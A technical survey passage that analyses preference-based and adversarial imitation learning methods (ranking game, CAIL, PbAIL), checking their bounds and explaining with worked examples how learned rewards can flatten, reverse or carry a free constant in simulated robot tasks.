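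In the formula for R*, w approaches 1 as the agent approaches the expert, and the reward approaches k/2 on everything they both do. A reward trained only on recent behaviour therefore becomes flat just as the agent succeeds, whereas one trained on the full history keeps some contrast because ρ_A still includes the clumsy early attempts. Sikchi and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards were not reusable or robust, even though the policies were good. The flattening explains this for the first variant. The reason is less obvious for the second, and they mention the problem in only one sentence.

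### One demonstration on simulated robots

The main experiments use MuJoCo, a standard physics simulator in this field. Each method received one expert trajectory containing states but no actions. This is harder than ordinary imitation because the agent has to find out which actions produce the states it sees, like someone learning from a video. The experts were soft actor-critic agents trained on the true reward. The table gives the return after two million steps, averaged over five runs and normalised so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

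| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial imitation from states (GAIfO) | 81.1 | 13.5 | 83.8 | 20.1 | 3.9 |
| OPOLO | 89.6 | 88.9 | 79.2 | 93.4 | 24.9 |
| f-IRL | 97.5 | 96.1 | 101.2 | 71.2 | 77.9 |
| Ranking game with the older loss, recent behaviour | 86.5 | 90.7 | 75.6 | 82.4 | 94.5 |
| Ranking game with the older loss, full history | 92.3 | 96.8 | 94.4 | 78.1 | 91.3 |
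| Ranking game with L_k, recent behaviour | 87.1 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 98.9 | 96.8 |
| Ranking game with L_k, full history | 99.3 | 101.1 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 94.5 |

Humanoid is the hardest of these tasks, with 376 numbers in each observation and 17 joint torques to control. The ranking game nearly matches the expert on this task, while OPOLO, then the strongest published method of its kind according to Sikchi and colleagues, reaches a quarter of the expert's score.

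The two rows with the older loss, which maximises the gap, keep the ranking game's network sizes, reward clipping and update schedule. They still score above 90 on Humanoid, so the new loss, L_k, can't be the main reason for the result there. It seems to matter more on Ant, where the scores rise from about 80 to well above 90. But the rows with L_k also include the interpolated rankings, so even this difference does not isolate the loss. L_k has a clearer advantage in learning speed, as both variants needed fewer steps than their counterparts with the older loss.

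Such results may not fully carry over to human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues compared demonstrations from trained agents with demonstrations from human operators, and found that the best design for one kind often isn't the best for the other. For example, the AIRL reward did best with artificial demonstrations, while −log(1 − D) did best with human ones. They warn that testing only with artificial demonstrations may favour algorithms that do poorly with human ones.

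### Door and Pen: when imitation alone fails

A single ranking was not enough on two manipulation tasks, Door and Pen. In Door, a gripper has to open a door, and in Pen, a simulated five-fingered hand has to turn a pen to a given orientation. Success is rare during exploration, and none of the earlier methods that learn from states alone could imitate the expert, even with more demonstrations. The ranking game with interpolated trajectories also failed.

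When Sikchi and colleagues added offline rankings of ten trajectories, the agent learned both tasks. T-REX, which learns from rankings alone, also failed to solve the tasks from 10, 20 or 50 imperfect trajectories, and it still fell short of the expert when its rankings included the expert's trajectory. It seems that the demonstration defines the goal while the rankings show which failures come closer to it.

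The result is less practical than it sounds because of where those ten trajectories came from. Sikchi and colleagues took them from the replay buffer of an agent trained on the true reward, and ranked them by that reward. A person could have done the ranking, but the buffer probably contained the agent's whole progression from failure to success, and someone without a reward function would not have those trajectories.

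They also tested wrong labels on Door by reversing a share of the comparisons between short pieces of the offline trajectories. The agent still came close to the expert when 60% of the comparisons were reversed. Their explanation is that the offline rankings only shape the reward, while the expert's demonstration determines which behaviour is optimal.

This can't be quite right. With 60% of the labels reversed, most of the comparisons are wrong, so they should be worse than no comparisons at all. Yet the agent failed on Door without any offline rankings, so some of the benefit must come from something other than correct labels. Including the offline trajectories in the reward network's training may itself help, since they show stages of the task that the agent has not reached. Sikchi and colleagues did not test this, which they could have done by adding the trajectories with random labels.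 They list the lack of any method for handling noisy preferences as a limitation of their work.

### CAIL: using rankings to weight the demonstrations

The ranking game assumes that the expert deserves the top rank. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) dropped this assumption in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*. (They are a different group from the one that later named virtual preferences.) Their method, CAIL, starts from a collection of demonstrations that can range from optimal to complete failures, together with a ranking of a few of them. Treating the whole collection as expert data would teach the agent to reproduce the mixture, so CAIL gives each demonstrated state-action pair a weight β(s, a), called its confidence, and imitates the weighted collection.

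The imitation part is AIRL with the weights in the discriminator's loss. If ρ_D is the occupancy measure of the demonstrations, the same derivation as before gives the best discriminator as

D* = β · ρ_D / (β · ρ_D + ρ_A).

A demonstration pair with a weight near zero therefore looks like the agent's own behaviour and no longer counts as better. A weight above 1 strengthens the preference for the pair.

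The ranking is used to learn the weights, in two nested optimisation problems. Each round goes as follows.

1. The system takes a trial training step on the imitation model with the current weights.
2. It adds up the reward that the trial model gives to each ranked trajectory. Each pair in the wrong order adds a penalty equal to the difference between the two totals, and pairs in the right order add nothing.
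3. It works backwards through the trial step to find how a small change in each weight would have changed the penalty, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.
4. It discards the trial step and takes a real one with the new weights.

If the trial model scores a trajectory that collides with an obstacle above one that avoids it, the weights go down for any demonstrated steps near the obstacle that contributed to that score. This includes steps in unranked demonstrations, so a ranking of ten trajectories can affect the weights of two hundred.

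Zhang, Cao and colleagues prove that the ranking penalty never increases from one round to the next. They also prove that the smallest squared gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights, over T rounds, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. This guarantees a rate of only 1/T^(1/4) for the gradient itself. They assume for the proof that a step towards better imitation of the weighted demonstrations also tends to reduce ranking errors, which is plausible when some demonstrations are good. They list as a limitation that no set of weights can help if none of the demonstrations contains useful behaviour.

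Zhang, Cao and colleagues ran experiments on two MuJoCo tasks, Ant and Reacher (in which a small arm has to touch a target), and on a simulated and a real robot arm. Both robot arms had to carry a bottle around an obstacle. For the MuJoCo tasks, a fifth of the demonstrations came from a fully trained policy and the rest from four earlier stages of its training. For the robot arms, they built trajectories by hand, ranging from nearly direct paths to ones with collisions. They ranked 5% of the 200 trajectories in each task.

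AIRL without weights, an ordinary imitation method, did poorly when trained on the mixture. On Reacher it scored −25.9, compared with −7.8 for CAIL and −4.3 for the best available policy. On the real arm, AIRL averaged −598 with enormous variation between runs, while CAIL scored −34 and delivered the bottle in all 100 trials. The strongest competitor in most tasks was 2IWIL, which needs a numerical confidence for some of the demonstrations. Zhang, Cao and colleagues used evenly spaced numbers based on the ranking, which may have put 2IWIL at a disadvantage.

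On Ant, CAIL scored 3,826 and 2IWIL scored 3,474, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). CAIL's advantage on the simulated arm was not significant either (p = 0.10). The reported differences on Reacher and the real arm were significant, but those tests compared CAIL with methods that score well below 2IWIL in the paper's table. CAIL's lead over 2IWIL on these two tasks is still several times as large as the variation between runs, so it is probably real.

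A further test removed the optimal demonstrations from Ant. CAIL again did best, this time significantly better than 2IWIL (p = 0.0067). The score of unweighted AIRL rose at first and then fell back to about the average return of the demonstrations, which is the clearest case so far of the implicit ranking doing harm in continuous control. The agent outperforms most of the demonstrations for a while, but the discriminator then learns to distinguish its better behaviour from theirs, and the reward drives it back towards them.

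CAIL needed very little ranking data on Reacher. It scored −8.0 with two ranked trajectories (one comparison) and −7.8 with all 200 ranked. T-REX, which has to learn the entire reward from rankings, improved from −84 to −27 over the same range. The demonstrations for this task came from only five policies, so one comparison may have been enough to shift the weights towards the better demonstrations. CAIL could well need more comparisons when demonstrations mix good and bad steps less regularly.

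### One network for demonstrations and preferences

Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences*, explain why simply training the discriminator on annotators' comparisons as well as on demonstrations works badly. An annotator's preference between two trajectories should stay the same over time, but the discriminator's output depends on the current policy. When the agent matches the expert, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything and can't rank any two trajectories. The preference loss, which trains the discriminator to keep a fixed order, then conflicts with the adversarial loss, which pushes its output to be the same everywhere.

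Their solution is to remove the current policy from the quantity that the preferences constrain. Let π(a | s) be the probability density that the agent's current policy gives to an action, and q(a | s) the density under the demonstrator's. The network learns

ψ(s, a) = log q(a | s) − log π(a | s),

the logarithm of a density ratio, by telling demonstrations from agent behaviour as before. (Taranovic and colleagues use the opposite sign in their derivation.) Adding log π(a | s), which the system can compute from the policy, leaves log q(a | s). This no longer depends on the agent. If the agent's density for pressing a button is 0.5 in some state and the demonstrator's is 0.8, then ψ is 0.47. If the agent later reaches 0.8, ψ drops to 0, but the sum is log 0.8 = −0.22 in both cases.

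The estimated return of a trajectory is the sum of ψ + log π over its steps. For each comparison, a hinge loss adds a penalty only if the preferred trajectory has the lower estimated return. The sigmoid loss of the Bradley–Terry model keeps pushing the two returns apart even when they are already in the right order. Taranovic and colleagues found that this made training unstable, particularly for trajectories of similar quality. Leaving out the log π term also led to poor results, as expected from their argument.

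The agent trains on ψ alone because the log π term quickly came to dominate and made soft actor-critic's value estimates unreliable. The preferences therefore affect the agent indirectly, through the network that both losses share. The theory doesn't exactly cover training on ψ alone, but Taranovic and colleagues expect it to affect the speed of learning more than the final policy.

The experiments covered six simulated manipulation tasks from Meta-World, such as pressing a button or opening a window, with ten runs per task. A simulated annotator made online comparisons, judging pairs of the agent's own trajectories during training. With one expert demonstration, the method learned faster than PEBBLE, an established way of training soft actor-critic on online comparisons, and two versions of PEBBLE that also used the demonstration. Without any comparisons, success rates levelled off early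 and stayed low.

For the window-opening task, they varied both kinds of feedback. The imperfect demonstrations came from partly trained policies that usually failed. The table shows some of the success rates, as percentages.

| Comparisons per 5,000 steps | No demonstration | 1 expert | 9 expert | 1 imperfect | 9 imperfect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 55 | 87 | 7 | 28 |
| 1 | 8 | 77 | 88 | 75 | 92 |
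| 5 | 65 | 85 | 92 | 83 | 93 |
| 20 | 98 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 95 |

Imperfect demonstrations and one comparison per 5,000 steps are each nearly useless alone, but together they reach a success rate of 75% with one demonstration and 92% with nine. The demonstrations probably bring the agent near the window handle, where even a few comparisons can separate useful movements from useless ones. With 20 comparisons per 5,000 steps, demonstration quality has little effect on the final success rate. Some success rates in the full grid fall as feedback increases, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

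The agent can also outperform its demonstrator. On a harder lever-pulling task, the demonstrator succeeded in 22% of attempts. The agent's final success rate was higher on average, but still below 50%, and it varied widely between runs. On HalfCheetah, the method had no advantage over PEBBLE, which learned faster at first and ended at about the same level.

The system trains only on the latest 300 comparisons to save computing time. At the standard rate of 20 per 5,000 steps, these cover the last 75,000 steps. Taranovic and colleagues doubt that comparisons of older behaviour contribute much, but McKinney and colleagues' results on HalfCheetah suggest that a reward network no longer trained on weak behaviour may guide a new agent badly. In this system, the demonstrations still provide some contrast with the agent's current behaviour. The annotator, however, has to keep making comparisons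 while the agent trains, a total of 3,200 over a run of 800,000 steps at the standard rate.

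## Virtual preferences against a changing agent (2024)

Taranovic and colleagues needed an annotator throughout training. Zhang and colleagues used offline preferences instead. Their method, *preference-based adversarial imitation learning* (PbAIL), combines these with virtual preferences that change as the agent changes.

### From a claim about policies to a loss on single steps

The derivation begins with a strong assumption: the behaviour policy b is better than every other policy. Zhang and colleagues put this into the Bradley–Terry model by treating whole policies as the items under comparison. Let v_b be the expected discounted return of the behaviour policy under the learned reward r, and v_π the same for some other policy π. The probability that b wins is then σ(v_b − v_π). Since b is supposed to beat every π, they look for the reward that makes the hardest case as likely as possible:

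max over r, min over π, of log σ(v_b − v_π).

The function log σ rises with its argument, so the hardest case is the policy with the highest return under r, and finding that policy is ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward, meanwhile, should widen the gap in favour of the recordings. This is the game of adversarial imitation with a sigmoid wrapped around the gap. (Offline data often come from several policies. A 2008 theorem by Syed and colleagues still allows a single b, because exactly one policy has any given occupancy measure, including one averaged over several policies.)

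Taken literally, the objective can be maximized by a constant reward, which is useless. The policies in the minimum include b, and b is preferred to itself with probability ½, so the worst-case probability can't exceed ½. A constant reward reaches ½, as does any reward under which b is optimal. In training, the learned reward becomes informative through comparisons with the agent's current policy.

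Estimating v_b and v_π from sampled trajectories gives noisy results, so Zhang and colleagues replace the comparison of returns with many comparisons of single steps. Write x for a state-action pair from the behaviour policy and x′ for one from the agent. Their lower bound is

log σ(v_b − v_π) ≥ Σ ρ_b(x) · ρ_π(x′) · log σ(r(x) − r(x′)),

where the sum runs over all combinations of x and x′. Sampling x from the offline data and x′ from the replay buffer turns the right-hand side into a loss to minimise:

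L_virtual = −average of log σ(r(x) − r(x′)).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss for an annotator who preferred x to x′. In the Pusher example, the reward network might assign 0.7 to a recorded push and 0.9 to an arm waving in an empty corner. The predicted probability that the push is preferred is then σ(−0.2), or 0.45, and the loss is 0.80. The update raises the reward of the push and lowers that of the waving, a correction that offline preferences alone could not provide.

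The same formula had already appeared in image generation. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, trained a network to estimate the probability that a real picture looks more realistic than a randomly chosen generated one. She argued that an ordinary discriminator doesn't use the fact that half of the images in each batch are fake. If the fakes start to look real, the scores of the real images should fall relative to theirs. PbAIL derives the same loss from preferences, but its agent treats r as a reward and learns by trial and error, whereas an image generator can learn by following the gradient of the score through each picture.

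### Checking the bound

Zhang and colleagues justify the lower bound with Jensen's inequality and call the bound tight. By Jensen's inequality, a concave function of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the function, provided the weights sum to 1. Here ρ_b and ρ_π each sum to 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 the weights on the right-hand side sum to 10,000, and the inequality does not apply directly.

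The bound is still correct, though the argument below is not in the paper. Let m = 1/(1 − γ), and let p and q be the two occupancy measures divided by m, so that each sums to 1. Let d be the average of r(x) − r(x′) with x drawn from p and x′ from q, and let ℓ be the average of −log σ(r(x) − r(x′)). Then v_b − v_π = m · d, and the right-hand side of the bound is −m² · ℓ.

1. Jensen's inequality does apply to p and q, and gives −log σ(d) ≤ ℓ.
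2. For any m ≥ 1, 1 + e^(−md) ≤ (1 + e^(−d))^m. Taking logarithms gives −log σ(md) ≤ −m · log σ(d).
3. Putting these together, −log σ(v_b − v_π) ≤ m · ℓ ≤ m² · ℓ, which is the claimed bound with the signs reversed.

But the bound is far from tight. If the reward is the same everywhere, the left-hand side is log ½, or −0.69, and the right-hand side is about −6,931. The two sides are never equal for finite rewards, because ℓ is always positive and m² is larger than m. Even the tighter version, with m in place of m², would give −69 on the right-hand side.

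None of this breaks the algorithm. The factor m² multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't change which reward is best, and the training loss omits it by averaging over samples. Sampling evenly from the recordings and the buffer also ignores the discounting in ρ, which is a common shortcut. But the looseness does undermine the idea that the step-by-step loss is a close stand-in for the original objective. Suppose the agent is fixed and the recordings score slightly higher than it does. Multiplying the reward by a large enough number then brings log σ(v_b − v_π) arbitrarily close to its maximum, however the reward ranks individual steps. L_virtual behaves differently because scaling up the reward also scales up every comparison in which the agent's step scores higher. If the agent and the recordings visit the same pairs, L_virtual has a finite optimum, and this optimum determines what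 the agent learns.

### Alternating updates

PbAIL minimises L_pref + L_virtual with equal weights, where L_pref is the usual loss on the offline preferences. L_pref compares clips of 60 steps (30 in Pusher) by their summed rewards, while L_virtual compares single steps. Leaving aside a correction for unreliable virtual preferences, each round goes as follows.

1. The agent takes a step in the environment and stores it in the replay buffer.
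2. The system draws a batch of recorded steps and a batch from the buffer.
3. The reward network takes one gradient step on L_pref + L_virtual.
4. Soft actor-critic takes one improvement step, using the current reward on steps from the buffer.

(The paper's pseudocode stores new steps in the offline dataset instead. This must be a slip, since the agent's own steps would then count as recordings and win virtual comparisons.)

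Neither the reward function nor the agent trains to convergence before the other is updated. The reward changes slowly, and the comparisons draw on the agent's whole history, as in the variant of Sikchi and colleagues' ranking game in which the reward is the leader. Zhang and colleagues' buffer had room for every step of training, so the agent's first clumsy movements are still in the comparisons when training ends.

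Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, had done the same with an ordinary discriminator. They note that to recover the comparison with the current policy, each buffered step would have to be weighted by how often the current policy visits it relative to how often it appears in the buffer. These weights are hard to estimate and can make the updates erratic, and the method worked well without them. It needed about a tenth as much interaction with the environment as earlier methods. Leaving out the weights has a further effect in PbAIL, because the old steps also influence how the reward ranks good and bad behaviour.

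### What the virtual loss teaches on its own

Take two state-action pairs, x and y. In a virtual comparison between them, x wins if the system draws x from the recordings and y from the agent, which happens with probability p(x) · q(y). The opposite result has probability p(y) · q(x). Among all comparisons of these two pairs, x therefore wins a fraction

p(x)q(y) / (p(x)q(y) + p(y)q(x)) = w(x) / (w(x) + w(y)) = σ(log w(x) − log w(y)),

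where w = p/q is the density ratio. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual fraction. The prediction is σ(r(x) − r(y)), so the best reward satisfies r(x) − r(y) = log w(x) − log w(y) for every two pairs, and hence

r(x) = log w(x) + c

for some constant c.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in general that whenever winners and losers come independently from two distributions, the comparisons fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly. The scores are the logarithm of the density ratio, up to a constant. The proof does not require the winners to be better, so a perfect fit to the virtual comparisons is not evidence that the reward reflects the task.

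Zhang and colleagues' loss thus has the same optimum as the AIRL reward log D − log(1 − D), except for the constant. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, explain what an agent learns from such a reward. With c = 0, the agent's average reward per step is

Σ q(x) · log(p(x)/q(x)) = −KL(q ‖ p).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. If the reward and the policy keep adapting to each other, the process settles where the agent's occupancy measure equals that of the recordings. The agent then does what the recordings show, as often as they show it. (*f-IRL*, from 2020, adds that this reasoning fails for AIRL's original discriminator, which has the policy's action probabilities built into it. PbAIL's reward network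 has no such structure.)

KL(q ‖ p) is large if the agent does things the recordings rarely contain, but it can stay small if the agent leaves out some of what they do contain. Zhang and colleagues' recordings came from at least five policies per task. The actor in soft actor-critic draws its actions from a single bell curve centered on one action, so it usually can't reproduce five gaits at once. It may settle on one of them, and the virtual loss does not steer it toward the best one.

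### How the reward can reverse

To illustrate what this means for an agent that keeps improving, suppose every step is bad, typical or excellent, and the recordings are mostly typical. The table gives the shares of each kind of step and the resulting optimal rewards, with c = 0.

| Behaviour | Share of recordings | Share of early agent's steps | Share of late agent's steps | Reward against early agent | Reward against late agent |
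| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.05 | −1.39 | 1.39 |
| Typical | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.54 | 1.03 |
| Excellent | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.69 | −1.95 |

Early in training, the reward is useful because it discourages bad steps, which make up most of the agent's behaviour, and favours typical and excellent ones. It already ranks typical steps above excellent ones, but this hardly matters while most of the agent's steps are bad. Typical steps rank higher because they are nearly five times as common in the recordings as in the agent's behaviour, while excellent steps are only twice as common.

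Against the late agent, the rewards are in exactly the wrong order. Bad steps earn the most because the agent has almost stopped making them, and excellent steps earn the least because the agent now makes them seven times as often as they occur in the recordings. The agent's average reward has also fallen, from −0.84 per step to −1.04. By the virtual loss's measure, the excellent agent is further from the recordings than the clumsy one was.

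An agent trained with the virtual loss alone would be unlikely to reach the late stage, because the reward would first pull it back towards the recorded mixture. The same pull brought CAIL's unweighted competitor back to the average of its demonstrations on Ant. The late-stage problem arises when offline preferences or lucky exploration lead the agent to perform better than the recordings.

#### How old data in the buffer help

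The late column is based on comparisons with the current agent only, but PbAIL draws comparisons from the whole buffer. If half the buffer comes from the early agent and half from the late one, the shares of bad, typical and excellent steps are 0.425, 0.2 and 0.375, and the rewards become −0.75, 1.25 and −1.32. Typical behaviour again gets a higher reward than bad behaviour, but excellent behaviour still gets the lowest.

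With these numbers, excellent steps fall below bad ones once late behaviour makes up about a third of the buffer. The ranking reverses completely, with bad steps on top, only at about 97%. So a buffer that never discards anything protects well against learning to behave badly, but does much less to protect behaviour that is better than the recordings. No mixture of the early and late agents puts excellent steps above typical ones, because the recordings contain seven times as many typical steps as excellent ones and neither agent is clumsy enough to offset this.

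Old data in the buffer can even lead the agent to do slightly better than the recordings. Suppose the agent's mix of bad, typical and excellent steps exactly matches that of the recordings, but half of the buffer still holds its early behaviour. Comparing the recordings with only the current agent's behaviour would give every step the same reward. Comparing them with the whole buffer gives −0.92 for bad steps, 0.50 for typical ones and 0.29 for excellent ones, so the agent can still increase its reward by making fewer bad steps than the recordings contain.

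#### How offline preferences help

Only the offline preferences can make the reward function rank excellent behaviour highest, and they can far outweigh the virtual preferences. Against the late agent, the virtual loss is lowest when an excellent step gets 2.98 less reward than a typical one, or 179 less over a clip of 60 steps. A single offline preference for the excellent clip over the typical one would then contribute a loss of 179, while a completely flat reward has a virtual loss of only 0.69.

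Adding the two losses therefore gives a result very different from their average. Suppose each recorded clip contains only one kind of step, the annotator's labels are always correct, and each kind of comparison is equally common. Minimising L_pref + L_virtual against the late agent then gives typical steps about 0.09 more reward than bad ones, and excellent steps about 0.07 more than typical ones. These differences are small but in the right order, and over a whole clip they are enough to predict the annotator's choice with a probability of about 98% or more. Against the early agent, bad steps get about 2.8 less than typical ones, and excellent steps get 0.12 more. In this idealised case the two losses work well together, since virtual preferences push the agent strongly away from clumsy behaviour at the start and offline preferences settle the order of the better kinds.

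When Zhang and colleagues trained with exactly these two losses, the agent only roughly matched the return of its recordings on six of seven tasks, so the offline preferences evidently protected improvement much less than the calculation suggests. There are two likely reasons, though they did not test either.

One reason is that real clips mix good and bad steps. L_pref constrains only the sum of the rewards in each clip, so the virtual loss can still shift reward between steps as long as the totals stay in order. The other reason, probably the more serious one, is that the recordings in this experiment came from policies at about 20% of the reference performance, so they may not contain any excellent behaviour. Offline preferences then include no comparison that favours it, and a step that only the agent makes has a density ratio of zero, so its optimal reward under the virtual loss is minus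 infinity. This is the same problem as the Breakout tunnel, except that the comparisons now change with the agent and lower the reward for each new discovery as it becomes common.

### The free constant and episodes that end early

The constant c cancels in both losses, so it has not mattered so far. Training an ordinary discriminator on equal numbers of recorded and agent steps fixes c at zero, but the comparisons in PbAIL don't determine it.

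This matters in tasks such as Hopper, where episodes vary in length. The usual implementation gives zero reward after a fall, so the agent implicitly compares the rewards it could still earn with zero. The table below repeats the early reward from the example with three choices of c. The last two columns give the discounted return, at γ = 0.99, from an endless episode in which every step is of the same kind.

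| c | Bad step | Typical step | Excellent step | Endless bad behaviour | Endless typical behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | −3.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 | −339 | −46 |
| 0 | −1.39 | 1.54 | 0.69 | −139 | 154 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 3.54 | 2.69 | 61 | 354 |

All three rewards have the same loss. With c = −2, the robot does best by falling over immediately, even if it could hop as well as in the recordings. With c = 2, even bad behaviour earns more reward the longer it lasts, so the agent may settle for any movement that keeps it upright.

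Kostrikov and colleagues found both kinds of bias in adversarial imitation. They left a discriminator untrained, so it output 0.5 at every step, and used the reward −log(1 − D), which is always positive. On Hopper, the agent reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, without any information from the demonstrations. It had learned to stay up because every step gave a reward of 0.69. On two simulated robot-arm tasks, where the aim was to finish quickly, the same formula failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, because it rewards lingering near the demonstrated states.

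The log-ratio reward has the opposite bias at the start of training. When c = 0, its average for the agent is −KL(q ‖ p), which is never positive and is strongly negative while the agent is still easy to tell from the expert. In the example, the early agent receives −0.84 per step, so its expected return is −84 if its behaviour doesn't change, whereas falling ends the episode with very little loss. Switching to typical behaviour would be better still, but the agent first has to learn how. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents trained on this reward often learn to end the episode early instead.

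Their remedy is to also learn a reward for the time after an episode ends. The system adds an artificial absorbing state, marked by an extra input to the network, where the agent stays permanently. The discriminator is trained on absorbing states from both the expert and the agent, so it learns whether ending the episode is typical of the expert. The remedy should also work for virtual preferences. If the comparisons include absorbing states, they determine the reward for having fallen relative to the reward for hopping. Adding a constant c to both then changes every return by the same amount, so c no longer matters. Zhang and colleagues do not describe treating early endings this way.

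They apply *spectral normalisation* to the reward network, a technique from *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018). Miyato and colleagues were concerned that the log density ratio can be arbitrarily steep. If the recordings show one posture and the agent takes a slightly different one, the ideal discriminator's score jumps between them. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input. With common activation functions, the network's outputs for two inputs can then differ by no more than the distance between those inputs.

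This limit dampens the reversal. If a typical and an excellent step are 0.5 apart as inputs, their rewards can differ by at most 0.5. Without the limit, the virtual loss against the late agent would push them 2.98 apart. The offline preferences need a difference of only about 0.07 per step, so the limit barely affects them. It does not change the direction in which the virtual loss pushes, and it does not help if the two steps are far apart as inputs.

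Spectral normalisation does not determine the reward's constant either. It rescales a layer's weights but leaves its bias, the number added at the end, unchanged, as the formula in *Discriminator optimal transport* (2019) shows. Adding 2 to the output bias therefore raises every reward by 2 without changing any slope. Weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training, could limit the constant if it covers the biases. But Zhang and colleagues chose its strength separately for each task, and they set it to zero for the reward networks on Hopper and Walker2d, two of the tasks where a fall normally ends the episode.

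On Walker2d, the agent trained with the plain virtual loss and offline preferences scored about the same as a random policy in all five runs, with a raw return of about 17. The robot earns about one point for each step it stays up, so it must have fallen almost immediately. A learned reward with too low a constant would produce this result, but other training failures could too. Zhang and colleagues report neither episode lengths nor the level of the learned reward.

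## Estimating which virtual preferences are wrong (2024)

The plain virtual loss always favours the recorded step, so it can penalise the agent's best behaviour once the agent improves on the recordings. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to their assumption that the behaviour policy outperforms every other policy. When the recordings are imperfect, the offline preferences should help the agent do better than the recordings, which makes the assumption false. PbAIL still generates the same labels, but it also estimates how likely each one is to be correct.

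### An annotator who sometimes misreports

The model imagines a virtual annotator who compares a recorded step x with one of the agent's steps, x′. This annotator first forms a judgement that follows the Bradley–Terry model under the task's true reward. The annotator then reports the judgement faithfully with probability α(x, x′), and otherwise reports the opposite. This α is the *reliability* of the virtual preference. Nobody knows the true reward, so the learned reward r takes its place. With Δ = r(x) − r(x′), the probability of the report "x is better" is

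P = α · σ(Δ) + (1 − α) · σ(−Δ).

The first term covers the case where the judgement favours x and is reported correctly, and the second covers the case where it favours x′ and is reported falsely. The new virtual loss is the average of −log P. A second neural network, trained together with the reward network, outputs α.

Because σ(−Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ), the formula can also take this form, which is not in the paper:

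P = (1 − α) + (2α − 1) · σ(Δ).

The reward appears only in the last term, so the sign of 2α − 1 determines how the label affects training. If α is above one half, training raises the recorded step's reward relative to the agent's, as before. If α is one half, P is one half for any reward, so the label has no effect on the reward network. If α is below one half, the label is reversed, and training raises the reward of the agent's step relative to the recorded one.

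Suppose the reward network rates the agent's action 4 points above the recorded one. Then Δ = −4 and σ(Δ) = 0.018. The last column of the table gives the size of the loss's derivative with respect to Δ, which measures how strongly an update changes the two rewards.

| Reliability α | Probability of the label | Loss | Push on the reward difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.018 | 4.02 | 0.98, towards the recorded step |
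| 0.95 | 0.066 | 2.72 | 0.24, towards the recorded step |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.886 | 0.12 | 0.02, towards the agent's step |

At α = 0.1, the push is small because the reward already agrees strongly with the reversed label. More surprisingly, the first two rows show that allowing for 5% false reports removes three-quarters of the push. If the two rewards were equal, the same allowance would reduce the push only from 0.5 to 0.45. An allowance for errors therefore mainly weakens the labels that the current reward contradicts most, which is useful if the reward is right about those pairs and harmful otherwise.

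### The same formula in Atari and in crowdsourcing

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues allowed for one random answer in ten by replacing the Bradley–Terry probability P with 0.9P + 0.05. A random answer is wrong half the time, so 10% random answers means 5% wrong ones, and setting α = 0.95 in the rearranged formula gives the same expression. The 2018 correction is therefore a special case of Zhang and colleagues' correction with a fixed reliability, though they do not mention the connection.

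An α of 0.95 was reasonable for human labellers. The contractors in the Atari experiments mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, and error rates of that size did little damage in most games, though they significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Unlike the automatic labels of 2018, PbAIL's labels become less accurate as the agent improves, so no single α can fit both the beginning and the end of training.

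The general formula comes from research on ranking. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) introduced Crowd-BT, a model that ranks items such as documents from comparisons by anonymous paid workers. It estimates each worker's reliability along with the items' scores. Careful workers have a reliability near 1. Those who click at random have a reliability near one half, so their answers have almost no effect on the scores. Workers who misunderstood the instructions and consistently answer backwards have a reliability near 0, and the model reverses their answers.

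In *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds* (2021), Guoxi Zhang and Hisashi Kashima, who later developed PbAIL with Han Bao, brought this model to reinforcement learning. Their network, Deep Crowd-BT, estimates a separate reliability for each label from the annotator's identity, the labels other annotators gave the same pair, and the Bradley–Terry probability under the current learned reward. They tested it on recordings from four Atari games, with 2,500 simulated annotators who were right 70% of the time on average. Agents trained on the resulting rewards learned faster in all four games than agents whose rewards came from trusting every label or taking majority votes. They also reached the best final scores in Seaquest and Enduro.

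PbAIL drops the input about other people's labels because it has only one virtual annotator, which always answers "the recording is better". This loss matters because disagreement among crowd workers exposes careless ones, and that evidence does not depend entirely on the learned reward.

PbAIL's losses also lack a term that would have helped with the free constant in the reward. Chen and colleagues add an imaginary item with a fixed score and give every real item one win and one loss against it. Zhang and Kashima use the same method to keep rewards near zero.

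### The two inputs of the reliability network

PbAIL's reliability network receives the reward difference Δ and the index of the trajectory that contains the agent's step x′.

The reward difference suggests which step the virtual annotator would honestly have preferred. If the agent's step has a much higher reward than the recorded one, the annotator would probably have preferred the agent's step, so a label favouring the recorded step is probably wrong. But the estimate of a label's reliability then depends on the reward that the label is supposed to correct.

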